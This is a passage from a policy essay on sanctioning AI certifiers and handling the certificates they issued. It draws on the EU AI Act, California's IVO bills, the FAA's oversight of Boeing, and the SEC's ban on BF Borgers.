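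Suppose Bexley has 200 live certificates. The authority draws 40 of the files at random and finds three in which the evidence does not support the sign-off. The estimated defect rate is 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%, which would mean about 15 defective files among the 200.

The sample is small, so the true number of defective files could be quite different. For each possible number, the authority can calculate the chance that a random sample of 40 would include three or fewer defective files, and the chance that it would include three or more. If it rules out every number for which either chance is below 2.5%, the remaining range is 4 to 38 defective files, which is a 95% interval of 2% to 19%. The interval for Bexley's underlying error rate, which matters for certificates it has yet to issue, is slightly wider, at 1.6% to 20.4%.

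Suppose that, under its published policy, the authority demands a correction plan if more than 1% of files are defective, suspends the certifier above 5% and withdraws its designation above 15%. The sample is good evidence that Bexley's defect rate is above 1%, since even the low end of the interval is higher than that. It is much weaker evidence that the rate is above 5%. If exactly 10 of the 200 files were defective, or 5%, a sample of 40 would still include three or more of them 32% of the time. The defect rate alone is far from enough to justify withdrawal.

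The obvious next step is to read the other 160 files, which would take eight reviewers 40 working days at two days per file. The right response in the meantime depends on what is wrong with the first three.

| What the three files show | What the authority could justify |
|---|---|
| Missing signatures, but sound tests | A deadline for correcting the files |
| Serious errors, all in emotion recognition | Restriction, so that Bexley stops certifying those systems |
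| Serious errors by several assessors in different fields | A public specialist's second signature on new certificates, then suspension if the full review finds a rate above 5% |
| Results of tests that nobody carried out | Immediate suspension, and withdrawal if the investigation confirms the fraud |

Under Article 36, the authority must impose a sanction once it formally concludes that Bexley is failing, so it would have to set any correction deadline before then.

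The restriction in the second row needs some evidence that the errors didn't cluster in emotion recognition by chance. If eight of the 40 sampled files concerned emotion recognition, three unrelated errors would all fall among those eight only 0.6% of the time. But the authority would have found a cluster in any other field just as striking. With five fields of eight files each, the chance of all three errors falling in the same field is about 3%, which is still low enough to act on. The rest of Bexley's work may still have defects. If eight of its other 160 certificates were defective, a sample of 32 would miss all eight 16% of the time.

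Fraud changes how the authority decides, because it can no longer trust the certifier's other files. A certifier that invented results in three files may have invented more convincing ones elsewhere, and the authority would have to repeat tests to find out.

### Suspending a certifier before it has been heard

Sometimes waiting for a certifier's reply is too dangerous. In the two weeks Bexley needs to write its reply, it might sign ten more certificates or delete the records that would prove the case against it.

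American courts allow suspension before a hearing if a prompt hearing follows. In Barry v. Barchi (1979), New York's racing authorities had suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court held that they did not have to hear him first, because the test gave them good reason to act and the state had an important interest in honest racing. But they had still violated his rights, because state law did not assure him of a prompt hearing afterwards, and he could have served the whole suspension before anyone considered his side.

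A laboratory log that contradicts Bexley's file is about as strong a piece of evidence as a drug test, so it could support an immediate suspension. An anonymous email could support one only if someone had checked its claims. The order should stop only the work under suspicion, and someone other than the person who issued it should hear Bexley's response within days.

Neither Article 36(4) nor California's AB 1405 mentions suspending a certifier before it has replied. To do so, a European authority would have to rely on its national law. California's general administrative procedure law allows temporary emergency decisions when there is an immediate danger to public health, safety or welfare, but only if the agency has already adopted a regulation that permits them. The Government Operations Agency should adopt such a regulation before it registers anyone.

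A body that exercises a government's power on its behalf has less protection against losing that authority. A US statute lets the FAA rescind a delegation at any time, for any reason it considers appropriate. If Bexley's staff signed permits for a ministry under a similar law, the ministry could stop them immediately.

### How California would remove an auditor

SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to write procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation. In the text GovBuddy reproduces, the procedures must cover six matters:

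- failures to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- failure to keep adequate documentation
- conduct that reasonably calls the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence into question
- lapses in cybersecurity

An IVO could do excellent technical work and still lose its designation, for example if a thief stole a laptop containing details of Fenwick's model from an assessor's car. The agency must consider all six matters, but the statute does not make loss of designation automatic for any of them. The statute also does not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal, so the agency will have to include these in its procedures. The statutory deadline for the procedures is 1 January 2028. The agency would be wise to publish them with the criteria for choosing IVOs, which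 Newsom's order calls for by May 2027, so that everyone knows how an IVO can be removed before any IVO starts work.

Losing the designation would embarrass Bexley but wouldn't stop it assessing models. AB 1405 is harsher, because from 2029 removal from its auditor registry would end Bexley's right to sell covered audits in California. The agency can remove an auditor for any violation of the law and refer it to the attorney general. According to the text published by CalMatters, before removing an auditor the agency must give written notice of its reasons and a reasonable opportunity to "cure or contest" the removal. A chance to cure is fair to a firm that updated its details late but makes little sense for one that forged its results. The word "or" may allow the agency to offer such a firm only the chance to contest.

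The agency may investigate when it receives a report of a violation, but AB 1405 does not expressly provide for inspections without one. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on reports from insiders, and the law forbids auditors to stop employees from reporting violations or to punish them for it. If the agency determines that a licensed accounting firm has broken the law, it notifies the firm and the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The board has long experience with conflicts of interest, but it would need outside help to judge whether an auditor had properly tested a model's hacking ability.

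The state's November proposal would let officials revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence or expertise. Revocation would matter more than under SB 813, because the proposal would require developers to use a licensed IVO. A bill should therefore give the IVO a proper hearing and specify who takes over its unfinished assessments.

### Publication, appeal and return

People who rely on a certifier need to know quickly when an authority has acted against it, but an accusation can ruin a certifier before anyone has proved it, as an indictment did to the auditor Arthur Andersen. An authority should publish every sanction and its reasons, but not every inquiry it opens. If it suspends Bexley before a hearing, it should state in the notice that it has reached no conclusion.

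Bexley might also close its certification business when the authority's questions become hard to answer. Under Article 36, the authority must then withdraw the designation, but the public can't learn from a withdrawal after a voluntary closure whether the work was good. The authority should still finish the investigation, because otherwise Bexley's partners could apply again next year under another name, with a clean record.

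Article 36 sets up no special appeal, so Bexley would have to challenge a national authority in that country's courts and the Commission in the EU courts. It is hard to decide whether Bexley should keep certifying while it waits. If an appeal takes 18 months, a dishonest certifier could issue dozens of worthless certificates in that time, but an honest one that had to stop would probably go out of business. DigiNotar went bankrupt before judges ruled on its request for emergency relief. Unless the case involves fraud, a court could let Bexley continue while a public specialist checks each new certificate.

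The authority should also tell a suspended certifier what it has to show to get its powers back. The FAA went years without doing this for Boeing.

### The FAA and Boeing

Boeing employees certify some of the company's aircraft work on the FAA's behalf under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which began in 2009. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, the FAA wanted to standardise its oversight of companies like Boeing and reduce its own workload. Boeing's ODA unit carries out inspections, decides what to do about parts that depart from the approved design, and issues airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft matches its design and is safe to fly. Boeing pays the unit's members but must keep them free from pressure by the rest of the company.

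In October 2018 and March 2019, two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A House committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had failed several times to pass on important safety information. HSToday reports that the inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance and procedures had affected the result. In some ways this is worse than a broken rule, because people could follow the process and still approve a dangerous design.

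On 26 November 2019, the FAA took back from Boeing the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX. It left the rest of Boeing's delegated authority in place, according to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), and said it would issue the certificates itself until Boeing had working quality controls. This restriction did not address the main cause of the crashes. An inspector who signs off a finished aircraft can confirm that it has the approved software, but not that the FAA was right to approve that software. Congress addressed design approval separately in 2020 by limiting what the FAA could delegate on safety-critical design features.

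The FAA started smaller with the 787, after finding production problems that included structural flaws. Daily Times' *New Boeing 787 inspections signal tougher FAA oversight* reports that in early 2021 the FAA kept the authority to issue certificates for just four aircraft and warned that it could add others. On 15 February 2022, it took over issuing certificates for all 787s. That May, it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years instead of the usual five and listed improvements it expected to verify before the next renewal, including less interference with the ODA unit.

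In August 2023, FAA officials asked their superiors to return Boeing's authority to issue certificates, citing steady improvement. The inspector general found that the agency's own data indicated declining quality and that the agency had set no criteria for returning the authority. View from the Wing reports that the case for the 787 rested on only three inspections. The officials who made the request did not know that the FAA was still investigating claims of undue pressure on Boeing's unit.

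That same month, a fuselage with damaged rivets left Wichita for Boeing's factory in Renton, according to a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). Workers in Renton removed a panel called a door plug to repair the rivets but did not put back the bolts that held it. On 5 January 2024, before senior officials had approved the request, the panel blew out during an Alaska Airlines flight.

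Boeing had delivered that aircraft at the end of October 2023, when FAA staff were issuing every 737 MAX certificate. Removing Boeing's authority to sign the certificates did not stop a badly assembled aircraft from leaving the factory, because by the time anyone signed, the place where the bolts were missing was out of sight.

In October 2024, the inspector general recommended that the FAA set specific, measurable criteria for returning authority, and the FAA agreed to do so by 30 September 2025. The FAA renewed Boeing's whole ODA for another three years from 1 June 2025, four months before the criteria were due. In a letter to the Senate committee, it listed signs of stability it would look for, such as fewer jobs finished out of sequence and better control of changes. These are sensible things to measure, but Boeing and the public also need to know what level of each is good enough.

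The FAA (2025) then returned some of this authority to Boeing. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. In July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that over eight months it had found comparable production quality whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates. From 20 July 2026, Boeing could again issue them for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, more than six and a half years after it lost that authority for the MAX. The FAA still inspects and audits production, and Boeing's unit cannot approve the designs of the upcoming MAX 7 and MAX 10 on its own.

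Alternating weeks gave the FAA a much better basis for a decision than the three inspections of 2023, because the agency could compare Boeing's work with its own. But Boeing knew whose week it was, and the announcement gives no figures. Comparable results would also be reassuring only if the FAA's own checks were good, and those checks had missed the door plug defect. An AI authority could improve on the method by sending each new application at random to Bexley or a public laboratory, and planting a few flawed systems among the applications.

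### Why regulators hesitate

The FAA would have struggled to do Boeing's certification work itself. According to View from the Wing, the agency had about 400 certification engineers, while Boeing had at least 40,000 engineers. Few people could have replaced Boeing's unit. Withdrawing the entire ODA would also have delayed airlines and suppliers that had done nothing wrong.

AI regulators could become just as dependent on one certifier. *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that Newsom's September order asked experts to consider placing IVOs inside frontier laboratories to continually verify that each model's emergency shutoff works. The November proposal would also make independent testing compulsory during training. If Bexley were the only IVO able to do this testing at Fenwick, suspending it would force the state either to stop Fenwick's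 training run or to let the run continue without the required testing. An official facing that choice might well judge Bexley's faults too leniently.

The regulator may also have to rely on Bexley's own expertise to judge it. If the case depends on whether a test for bioweapons knowledge was adequate, the best witnesses may work at Bexley, at the developers it examines, or at competitors that want its clients.

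Officials who approved a certifier also have to explain why they did so. If the head of the authority praised Bexley when it was designated 18 months ago, withdrawing the designation now looks like an admission that her staff missed something. Leaving it in place causes her no trouble until an accident happens, while a suspension brings immediate complaints from developers. No one has shown that embarrassment motivated the FAA's 2023 request. The agency had a respectable reason for wanting to return the certificates, because doing so would free inspectors to look for problems earlier in production, where they are easier to find.

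### Making it easier to act

The most useful remedy is a reserve of people who can take over a certifier's work. Suppose Bexley carries out 50 assessments a year, each taking 60 working days. That is 3,000 working days, or about 15 people working 200 days each. A public team of five could handle the most urgent third if Bexley had to stop. The rest of the time, the team could repeat samples of certifiers' tests. Governments could also make certifiers agree in advance to take on one another's urgent work, though this would not help if only one certifier had the necessary skill.

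Automatic triggers would relieve officials of some of the blame. A certifier could lose the right to issue new certificates as soon as its insurance lapsed, its last qualified assessor left, or it failed to report a break-in within three days. These facts are easy to check. A trigger based on the number of errors a certifier reports would reward hiding them. Errors that an authority finds itself are safer to count, if it samples enough files.

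An expiry date has a similar effect, because the authority then has to decide whether to keep the certifier. The FAA's shorter renewals gave it that opportunity with Boeing in 2025, but it set the renewal date before the date for measurable criteria. It should have put the date for the criteria first.

A second authority is useful when the first is defending its own record. The Commission has this role under Article 37 and can impose the sanction itself, but the US inspector general could only make recommendations. The Boeing report made 16, and publishing them got the FAA to agree to set criteria. California has no equivalent of Article 37 for IVOs. The legislature could let the state auditor order a new investigation if the Government Operations Agency dropped a serious case without giving reasons.

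### Revocation as retaliation

All of these remedies make it easier to remove any certifier, including a good one that has angered someone powerful. For example, a governor might want to punish Bexley for failing a large local employer's model. SB 813's reference to conduct that "reasonably calls into question" an IVO's integrity is broad enough to serve as a pretext.

Governments do use official privileges to put pressure on private organisations. In 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the security clearances of several law firms and restrict their access to federal buildings, partly because of whom they had represented or employed. Four firms sued, and federal judges ruled for all four, but nine others reached agreements with the administration. A certifier that depends on one designation for all its income would find such pressure even harder to resist, and might soften a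 report before any open threat.

Companies can retaliate too. After failing an assessment, Fenwick could send the authority a dozen complaints about Bexley, each taking a week to answer, or encourage a rival certifier to do so. The authority should ask complainants to declare their commercial interests and deal with related complaints together. It should still consider Fenwick's complaints, because a developer is often the first to notice that an assessor does not understand its system.

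A certifier should never lose its licence solely because it made a harsh finding. If a developer says a certifier failed its model unfairly, a second team could repeat the test without knowing which firm ran it first or what it concluded. The authority should have to base any sanction on particular files or events and publish how it has treated other certifiers with similar faults. A judge could then more easily notice if only a governor's critics were losing their licences.

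These protections take time, and a certifier that is passing dangerous systems benefits from the delay. It is therefore reasonable to let an official impose a short restriction quickly, with a hearing soon afterwards, but to leave withdrawal to a panel whose members serve fixed terms and cannot be dismissed by the governor for a decision he dislikes.

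## What happens to certificates already issued

If the authority withdraws Bexley's designation, Bexley cannot sign new certificates. But developers still hold the 200 it has already signed, and their customers may be using the certified systems every day. The authority can cancel all the certificates, leave them all in force, or examine them and cancel only the bad ones.

Cancelling every certificate is quick and leaves no doubt about which ones still count. It also gives developers a strong reason to choose a careful certifier. But if 7.5% of Bexley's files are defective, as the authority's sample of 40 suggested, cancelling all 200 certificates would remove about 185 sound ones along with about 15 defective ones. At 60 working days per assessment, replacing them would take 12,000 working days, or a year's work for 60 people.

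Keeping every certificate valid protects developers and customers who relied on Bexley in good faith. This makes sense if Bexley lost its designation for a reason unrelated to its past work, such as lapsed insurance. But if its testing was poor, the authority would knowingly leave about 15 systems on sale without adequate evidence that they meet the requirements.

Sorting takes much less work than replacing every certificate. Reading all 200 files would take 400 working days at two days each, and reassessing the 15 systems with defective files would take another 900, for a total of 1,300. Even if three-quarters of the files were defective, the total would be 9,400 days, still less than the 12,000 needed to replace every certificate. But these figures assume that Bexley kept honest records. If it did not, the authority would have to repeat the tests.

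The authority also has to decide whether a certificate remains valid while its file awaits review. A reasonable rule would keep most certificates in force but suspend, until they are reviewed, those for systems that could do serious, irreversible harm.

### Sorting under the AI Act

Article 36 of the EU AI Act sets out how to sort the certificates that remain valid from those that do not. Bexley must notify developers within 10 days, but the article does not require anyone to tell the developers' customers, so a stadium could go on relying on Bexley's certificate for months. Customers should ask for a contract clause that requires the developer to tell them.

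The authority must make sure that Bexley's files are kept. It must also make them available on request to market surveillance authorities, and to notifying authorities in other member states. The article does not give the same right to a certifier that takes over Bexley's work, so that certifier may have to get the files through one of those authorities or from the developer.

Within three months of notifying the change to Bexley's designation, the authority must report to the Commission and the other member states on how the change affects Bexley's certificates. It must also require Bexley to suspend or withdraw any that were "unduly issued", within a reasonable period the authority sets. It then sends the details to the authorities in the developer's home country, which must act if the system might endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. This process is weak because it relies on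 Bexley to carry out the order, and Bexley may by then be bankrupt or uncooperative. Article 36 does not expressly let the authority cancel a certificate itself.

Article 36 also does not define "unduly issued". Suppose Bexley passed a system without running the tests, and the system turns out to meet every requirement. The certificate was unduly issued if the phrase refers to how Bexley reached its decision, but perhaps not if it refers to whether the decision was right. Under the article, the purpose of cancellation is to keep systems on the market in conformity, which favours the second reading. The first is more practical, because an authority can often tell from a file that the evidence was inadequate, but would need new tests to find out whether the system met the requirements.

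Certificates that Bexley issued properly can remain valid during a suspension or restriction in two ways. The authority can confirm within a month that the affected certificates pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and set a timetable for fixing Bexley's problems. Or it can confirm that Bexley will not issue, amend or reissue any relevant certificates in the meantime, and state whether Bexley can still look after the existing ones. If Bexley cannot, each developer has three months to confirm in writing that another qualified notified body has temporarily taken over. The second option does not require the authority to find that the systems are safe. Omitting that finding is acceptable if the suspension followed a break-in at Bexley's office, but much less so if it followed poor testing.

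The rules are stricter after a withdrawal. A properly issued certificate stays valid for nine months only if two conditions are met. The authority in the developer's home country must confirm that the system poses no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Another notified body must also take immediate responsibility for the system in writing and complete its own assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal. The table applies these rules to a face recognition system made by Fenwick, with a certifier called Harrow taking over from Bexley. The April date is an assumption.

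| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2029 | The authority withdraws Bexley's designation and notifies the Commission and the other member states |
| 11 March 2029 | Last day for Bexley to tell Fenwick |
| 10 April 2029 | Fenwick's home authority confirms that there is no risk, and Harrow takes responsibility in writing |
| 1 June 2029 | The authority's report on Bexley's certificates is due |
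| 1 December 2029 | The nine months end, and Fenwick's certificate lapses unless its home authority extends it |
| 1 March 2030 | Harrow must have completed its assessment; the old certificate can last no longer than this on a strict reading |
| 1 December 2030 | The old certificate can last no longer than this on a generous reading |

If the home authority finds no risk but no certifier will take responsibility, Fenwick loses the nine months and has to stop selling the system. Article 36 sets no deadline for the authority's confirmation after a withdrawal, so it is unclear whether Fenwick may sell the system between 1 March and 10 April. Because each developer's home authority decides, two of Bexley's clients with similar systems could get different decisions in different countries.

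Fenwick's old certificate expires nine months after the withdrawal, but Harrow has 12 months, so Harrow could meet its deadline and still leave Fenwick without a certificate for three months. The home authority can prevent this by extending the old certificate for "additional periods of three months, which shall not exceed 12 months in total". If the 12-month limit applies only to the extensions, Fenwick could receive four of them and keep the certificate for 21 months after the withdrawal. If the limit includes the first nine months, Fenwick could receive only one extension.

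The wording supports the longer period, because "periods" is plural and the shorter limit allows only one extension. The purpose of the rule supports the shorter period, which ends on the day Harrow's assessment is due. The legislature had no obvious reason to want the old certificate to last another nine months after that. Until a court settles the question, Fenwick should plan for March 2030.

A certifier that closes voluntarily must tell the authority and its clients as soon as possible, and at least a year ahead if the closure is planned. Its certificates may stay valid for nine months after it closes if another notified body agrees in writing to take responsibility for the systems they cover. That body must complete a full assessment of the systems within the nine months before it issues new certificates. The paragraph on closure does not provide for extensions or require anyone to confirm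 that the systems pose no risk.

A certifier under investigation could therefore close to try to spare its clients the risk check. The authority must still withdraw a closed certifier's designation, and the duty to review its certificates appears to apply after any withdrawal. It is less clear whether the stricter conditions for keeping those certificates valid also apply.

### When the certifier never validly held the post

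A certifier may do honest, competent work for years before somebody discovers that its appointment was invalid. If that voided all its past decisions, developers and customers would suffer for a mistake they could not have seen.

American courts have dealt with similar problems through the de facto officer doctrine, which treats the acts of someone who appeared to hold an office as valid even if a defect in the appointment later comes to light. The Supreme Court's *Ryder v. United States* (1995) quotes a legal encyclopedia that traces the doctrine to a fear of the chaos that would follow if people could challenge every act of every official with a doubtful title. In one early case, a judge from Louisiana filled in for a sick colleague in Texas and kept sitting after the colleague died. A man he sentenced challenged his authority only afterwards, and the Court rejected the challenge in 1891.

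Ryder, a member of the Coast Guard convicted of drug offences, had objected to the appointment of judges hearing his appeal while the case was still before them. A department's general counsel had appointed two of the three judges, although the Constitution reserves such appointments for the president, the courts and heads of departments. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to treat the panel's decision as valid and gave Ryder a new hearing before a properly appointed panel. It reasoned that people would have little incentive to challenge a doubtful appointment if they gained nothing by being right.

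In *Lucia et al. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018), the Supreme Court also required a different judge to rehear the case. The SEC had accused Raymond Lucia, who marketed a retirement strategy, of misleading clients. Cameron Elliot, one of the agency's administrative law judges, fined Lucia and his company $300,000 and barred him from the investment industry for life. The SEC's staff had chosen Elliot, but the Court held that his post was important enough that the commission itself had to appoint him. Lucia had objected in time, so he was entitled to a new hearing. Elliot could not conduct it, even if the commission had since appointed him properly, because the Court thought he could not be expected to approach the case as if he had never decided it.

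The Court left room for exceptions, suggesting that the original decision-maker could probably rehear a case if nobody else could hear it. An AI regulator with only one team able to judge a frontier model might need that exception, though borrowing experts from another agency would be fairer.

Judges and scholars still disagree about which past acts are invalid when an official lacked proper authority. In 2003, the Supreme Court again declined to apply the de facto officer doctrine, this time to an appeals panel that included a judge from a territorial court. In 2024, Judge Aileen Cannon relied on a strict rule against improperly appointed officials when she dismissed the classified-documents case against Donald Trump. A post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, argues that she overlooked earlier rulings that had let some past acts stand.

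These rulings concern federal officials, so they do not directly govern a Californian IVO or a European notified body. They would matter if Congress created a federal AI inspector. Suppose the wrong official appoints her, and she approves 40 models and refuses Fenwick's. If Fenwick challenges her appointment at its hearing, it has a strong claim to a new decision from someone else. The developers of the 40 approved models have no reason to complain, and a court would probably be reluctant to cancel their approvals over an objection a rival raised two years later.

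### Invalid appointment, incompetence and fraud

A defect in the inspector's appointment is not evidence that her tests were poor. The government could keep her 40 approvals in force while a properly appointed colleague reads the files and decides each case again, normally without needing to repeat the tests.

If the inspector was validly appointed but incompetent, her files are the best guide to which approvals to cancel. They might show that she tested face recognition well but didn't understand emotion recognition, so the government could concentrate on the emotion recognition approvals. If there was fraud, the files are no longer a reliable guide. A developer that helped to deceive her should lose its approval immediately, but one that she deceived deserves some time to arrange a new assessment.

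On 3 May 2024, the SEC (2024) charged the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with large-scale fraud. The charges covered audits and reviews used in more than 1,500 public filings between January 2021 and June 2023. CFO Dive, a trade publication that cites the SEC's order, reports at least 1,625 filings and disclosures. The firm had 369 mostly small clients with filings in that period, and at least 75% of those filings relied on work that broke professional standards.

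According to the SEC, staff copied old working papers on Borgers's instructions, changed the dates and presented them as new. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place and approvals that Borgers and a second reviewer never gave. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Both accepted a permanent ban from practising before the SEC, effective that day.

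The clients then had to find new auditors. The SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024) explains how the ban affected past work:

- Reports already filed did not need amending just because of the ban, but each company had to consider whether its own reports contained errors that did.
- A new annual report could not include a BF Borgers audit, even for an earlier year. A company that showed its 2023 accounts beside those for 2024 needed another auditor to audit 2023 again.
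- A company waiting for approval to sell shares had to replace any figures that BF Borgers had audited or reviewed.

Many clients had quarterly reports due within two weeks of the ban. On 20 May, the SEC (2024) gave a 30-day extension, instead of the usual five days, to companies that had already warned it they would be late, because there was a "finite number of qualified replacement accountants" (Bloomberg Law's *SEC Gives Former BF Borger Clients More Time to File Reports* (2024)). The law firm Debevoise (2024) expected investors' lawyers to look for ways to sue even innocent clients.

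The SEC's approach was a sensible compromise. It let the old filings stand but required companies to have the old audits redone if they wanted to use the figures in new filings. An AI authority could similarly require a fresh assessment before Fenwick sold a new version of a system that Bexley had certified. But it should be more willing than the SEC to reopen past assessments, because an unsafe AI system can keep doing harm for as long as someone runs it, while most of the harm from false accounts comes when people make decisions based on them.

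### Systems that have changed or spread

Bexley may have certified version 3 of Fenwick's system, while customers now use version 5. Harrow has to test version 5 to find out whether the system is safe today, and version 3 to find out whether Bexley was right to pass it. If version 4 fixed a serious flaw in version 3, testing only version 5 would miss Bexley's mistake, and the authority might trust other certificates that should be rechecked. Fenwick should therefore keep an exact copy of every certified version, including the safeguards that ran with it.

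Other companies may have built Fenwick's system into their own products, such as security cameras or concert ticket gates. If those companies adjusted the system for their own use, Harrow's findings about Fenwick's version may not apply to theirs. Bexley's 10-day notice goes to the developers whose certificates are affected, so these companies may not hear about the problem unless Fenwick has kept a list of them.

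Shutting a system down overnight can also be dangerous. A hospital that uses one to decide which scans a doctor should read first may have no staff to sort them by hand. If the fault is not urgent, the authority could ban new sales at once and give the hospital a few weeks to switch.

Recall is hardest if the developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's help. Under California's proposed licensing scheme, an IVO might have to judge such a model. Suppose Fenwick publishes the weights of a model that Bexley has passed, and 5,000 people download them. Eight months later, a re-test shows that the model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen. Fenwick can delete its files, websites can stop hosting copies, and a court can order known users to stop. Most hospitals and businesses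 would stop using the model, but the people most likely to misuse it would not.

If Fenwick ran the model only on its own servers, it could restrict the model or shut it down within minutes. A wrong pass is therefore much more harmful for a model with published weights, and a certifier should need stronger evidence before approving one. One option is to require approval from two certifiers. If each misses one unsafe model in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because certifiers tend to use similar tests. Another option is to require Fenwick to offer the model on its own servers for several months before publishing the weights, so outsiders have time to find flaws while it can still be shut down.

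Published weights do make a successor's work easier in one respect, because Harrow can test the exact model that Bexley passed and does not have to ask Fenwick for access.

### Handing the work to a successor

Under the AI Act, Harrow must accept responsibility for Fenwick's system before completing its own assessment. Harrow's insurer may object, and Harrow may agree to take only the simplest systems or the richest clients. Governments could make these transfers easier by covering successors for the first certifier's mistakes.

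Even certifiers willing to take over may not have enough staff, since qualified assessors are scarce. If the other certifiers could spare 20 assessors between them, they would have 4,000 working days in the 12 months allowed, enough for about 66 of Bexley's 200 systems. The other 134 could lose their certificates because nobody had time to examine them. The authority should decide which systems are examined first by how much harm each could do and how badly its users need it. If it leaves the choice to the market, the developers that pay most will probably come first.

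Good records would save time. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*, notified bodies must tell the authority about the certificates they issue and any they refuse, restrict, suspend or withdraw. They must also tell one another about refusals and withdrawals, and share relevant information on negative results with bodies that assess the same types of system. The authority should therefore already have a complete list of Bexley's certificates, which nobody had for the false ones created at DigiNotar. But a list of decisions does not show how Bexley reached them. To reassess a system, Harrow also needs:

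- an exact copy of the certified version, with a digital fingerprint that proves nobody has altered it, and a log of every later change
- the requirements Bexley applied, and any conditions it attached to the certificate
- the test questions and data, the settings, and all the raw results, including those from runs that Bexley discarded
- the rules for scoring each answer, and notes on any close calls
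- a description of the access Bexley had and anything Fenwick withheld
- the names of the people who ran each test and signed each decision, including subcontractors
- complaints and incidents since the certificate was issued
- a list of products that contain the system, and a note of whether anyone has published its weights

The raw results could save the most work. If Bexley tested honestly but scored too leniently, Harrow can rescore the original answers in a few days and rerun only the tests that were badly designed. If Harrow suspects fraud, it can repeat a random sample of the tests on the stored version and compare the two sets of answers. They will not match exactly, because many models give different answers to the same question, but large differences would need an explanation.

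Bexley should deposit these records with the authority when it signs each certificate, since a bankrupt or dishonest firm may not hand them over later. Fenwick will worry about leaks, especially of the model. Fenwick could keep the stored copy on its own premises and give the authority only the fingerprint, as long as the law required it to produce the copy on request.
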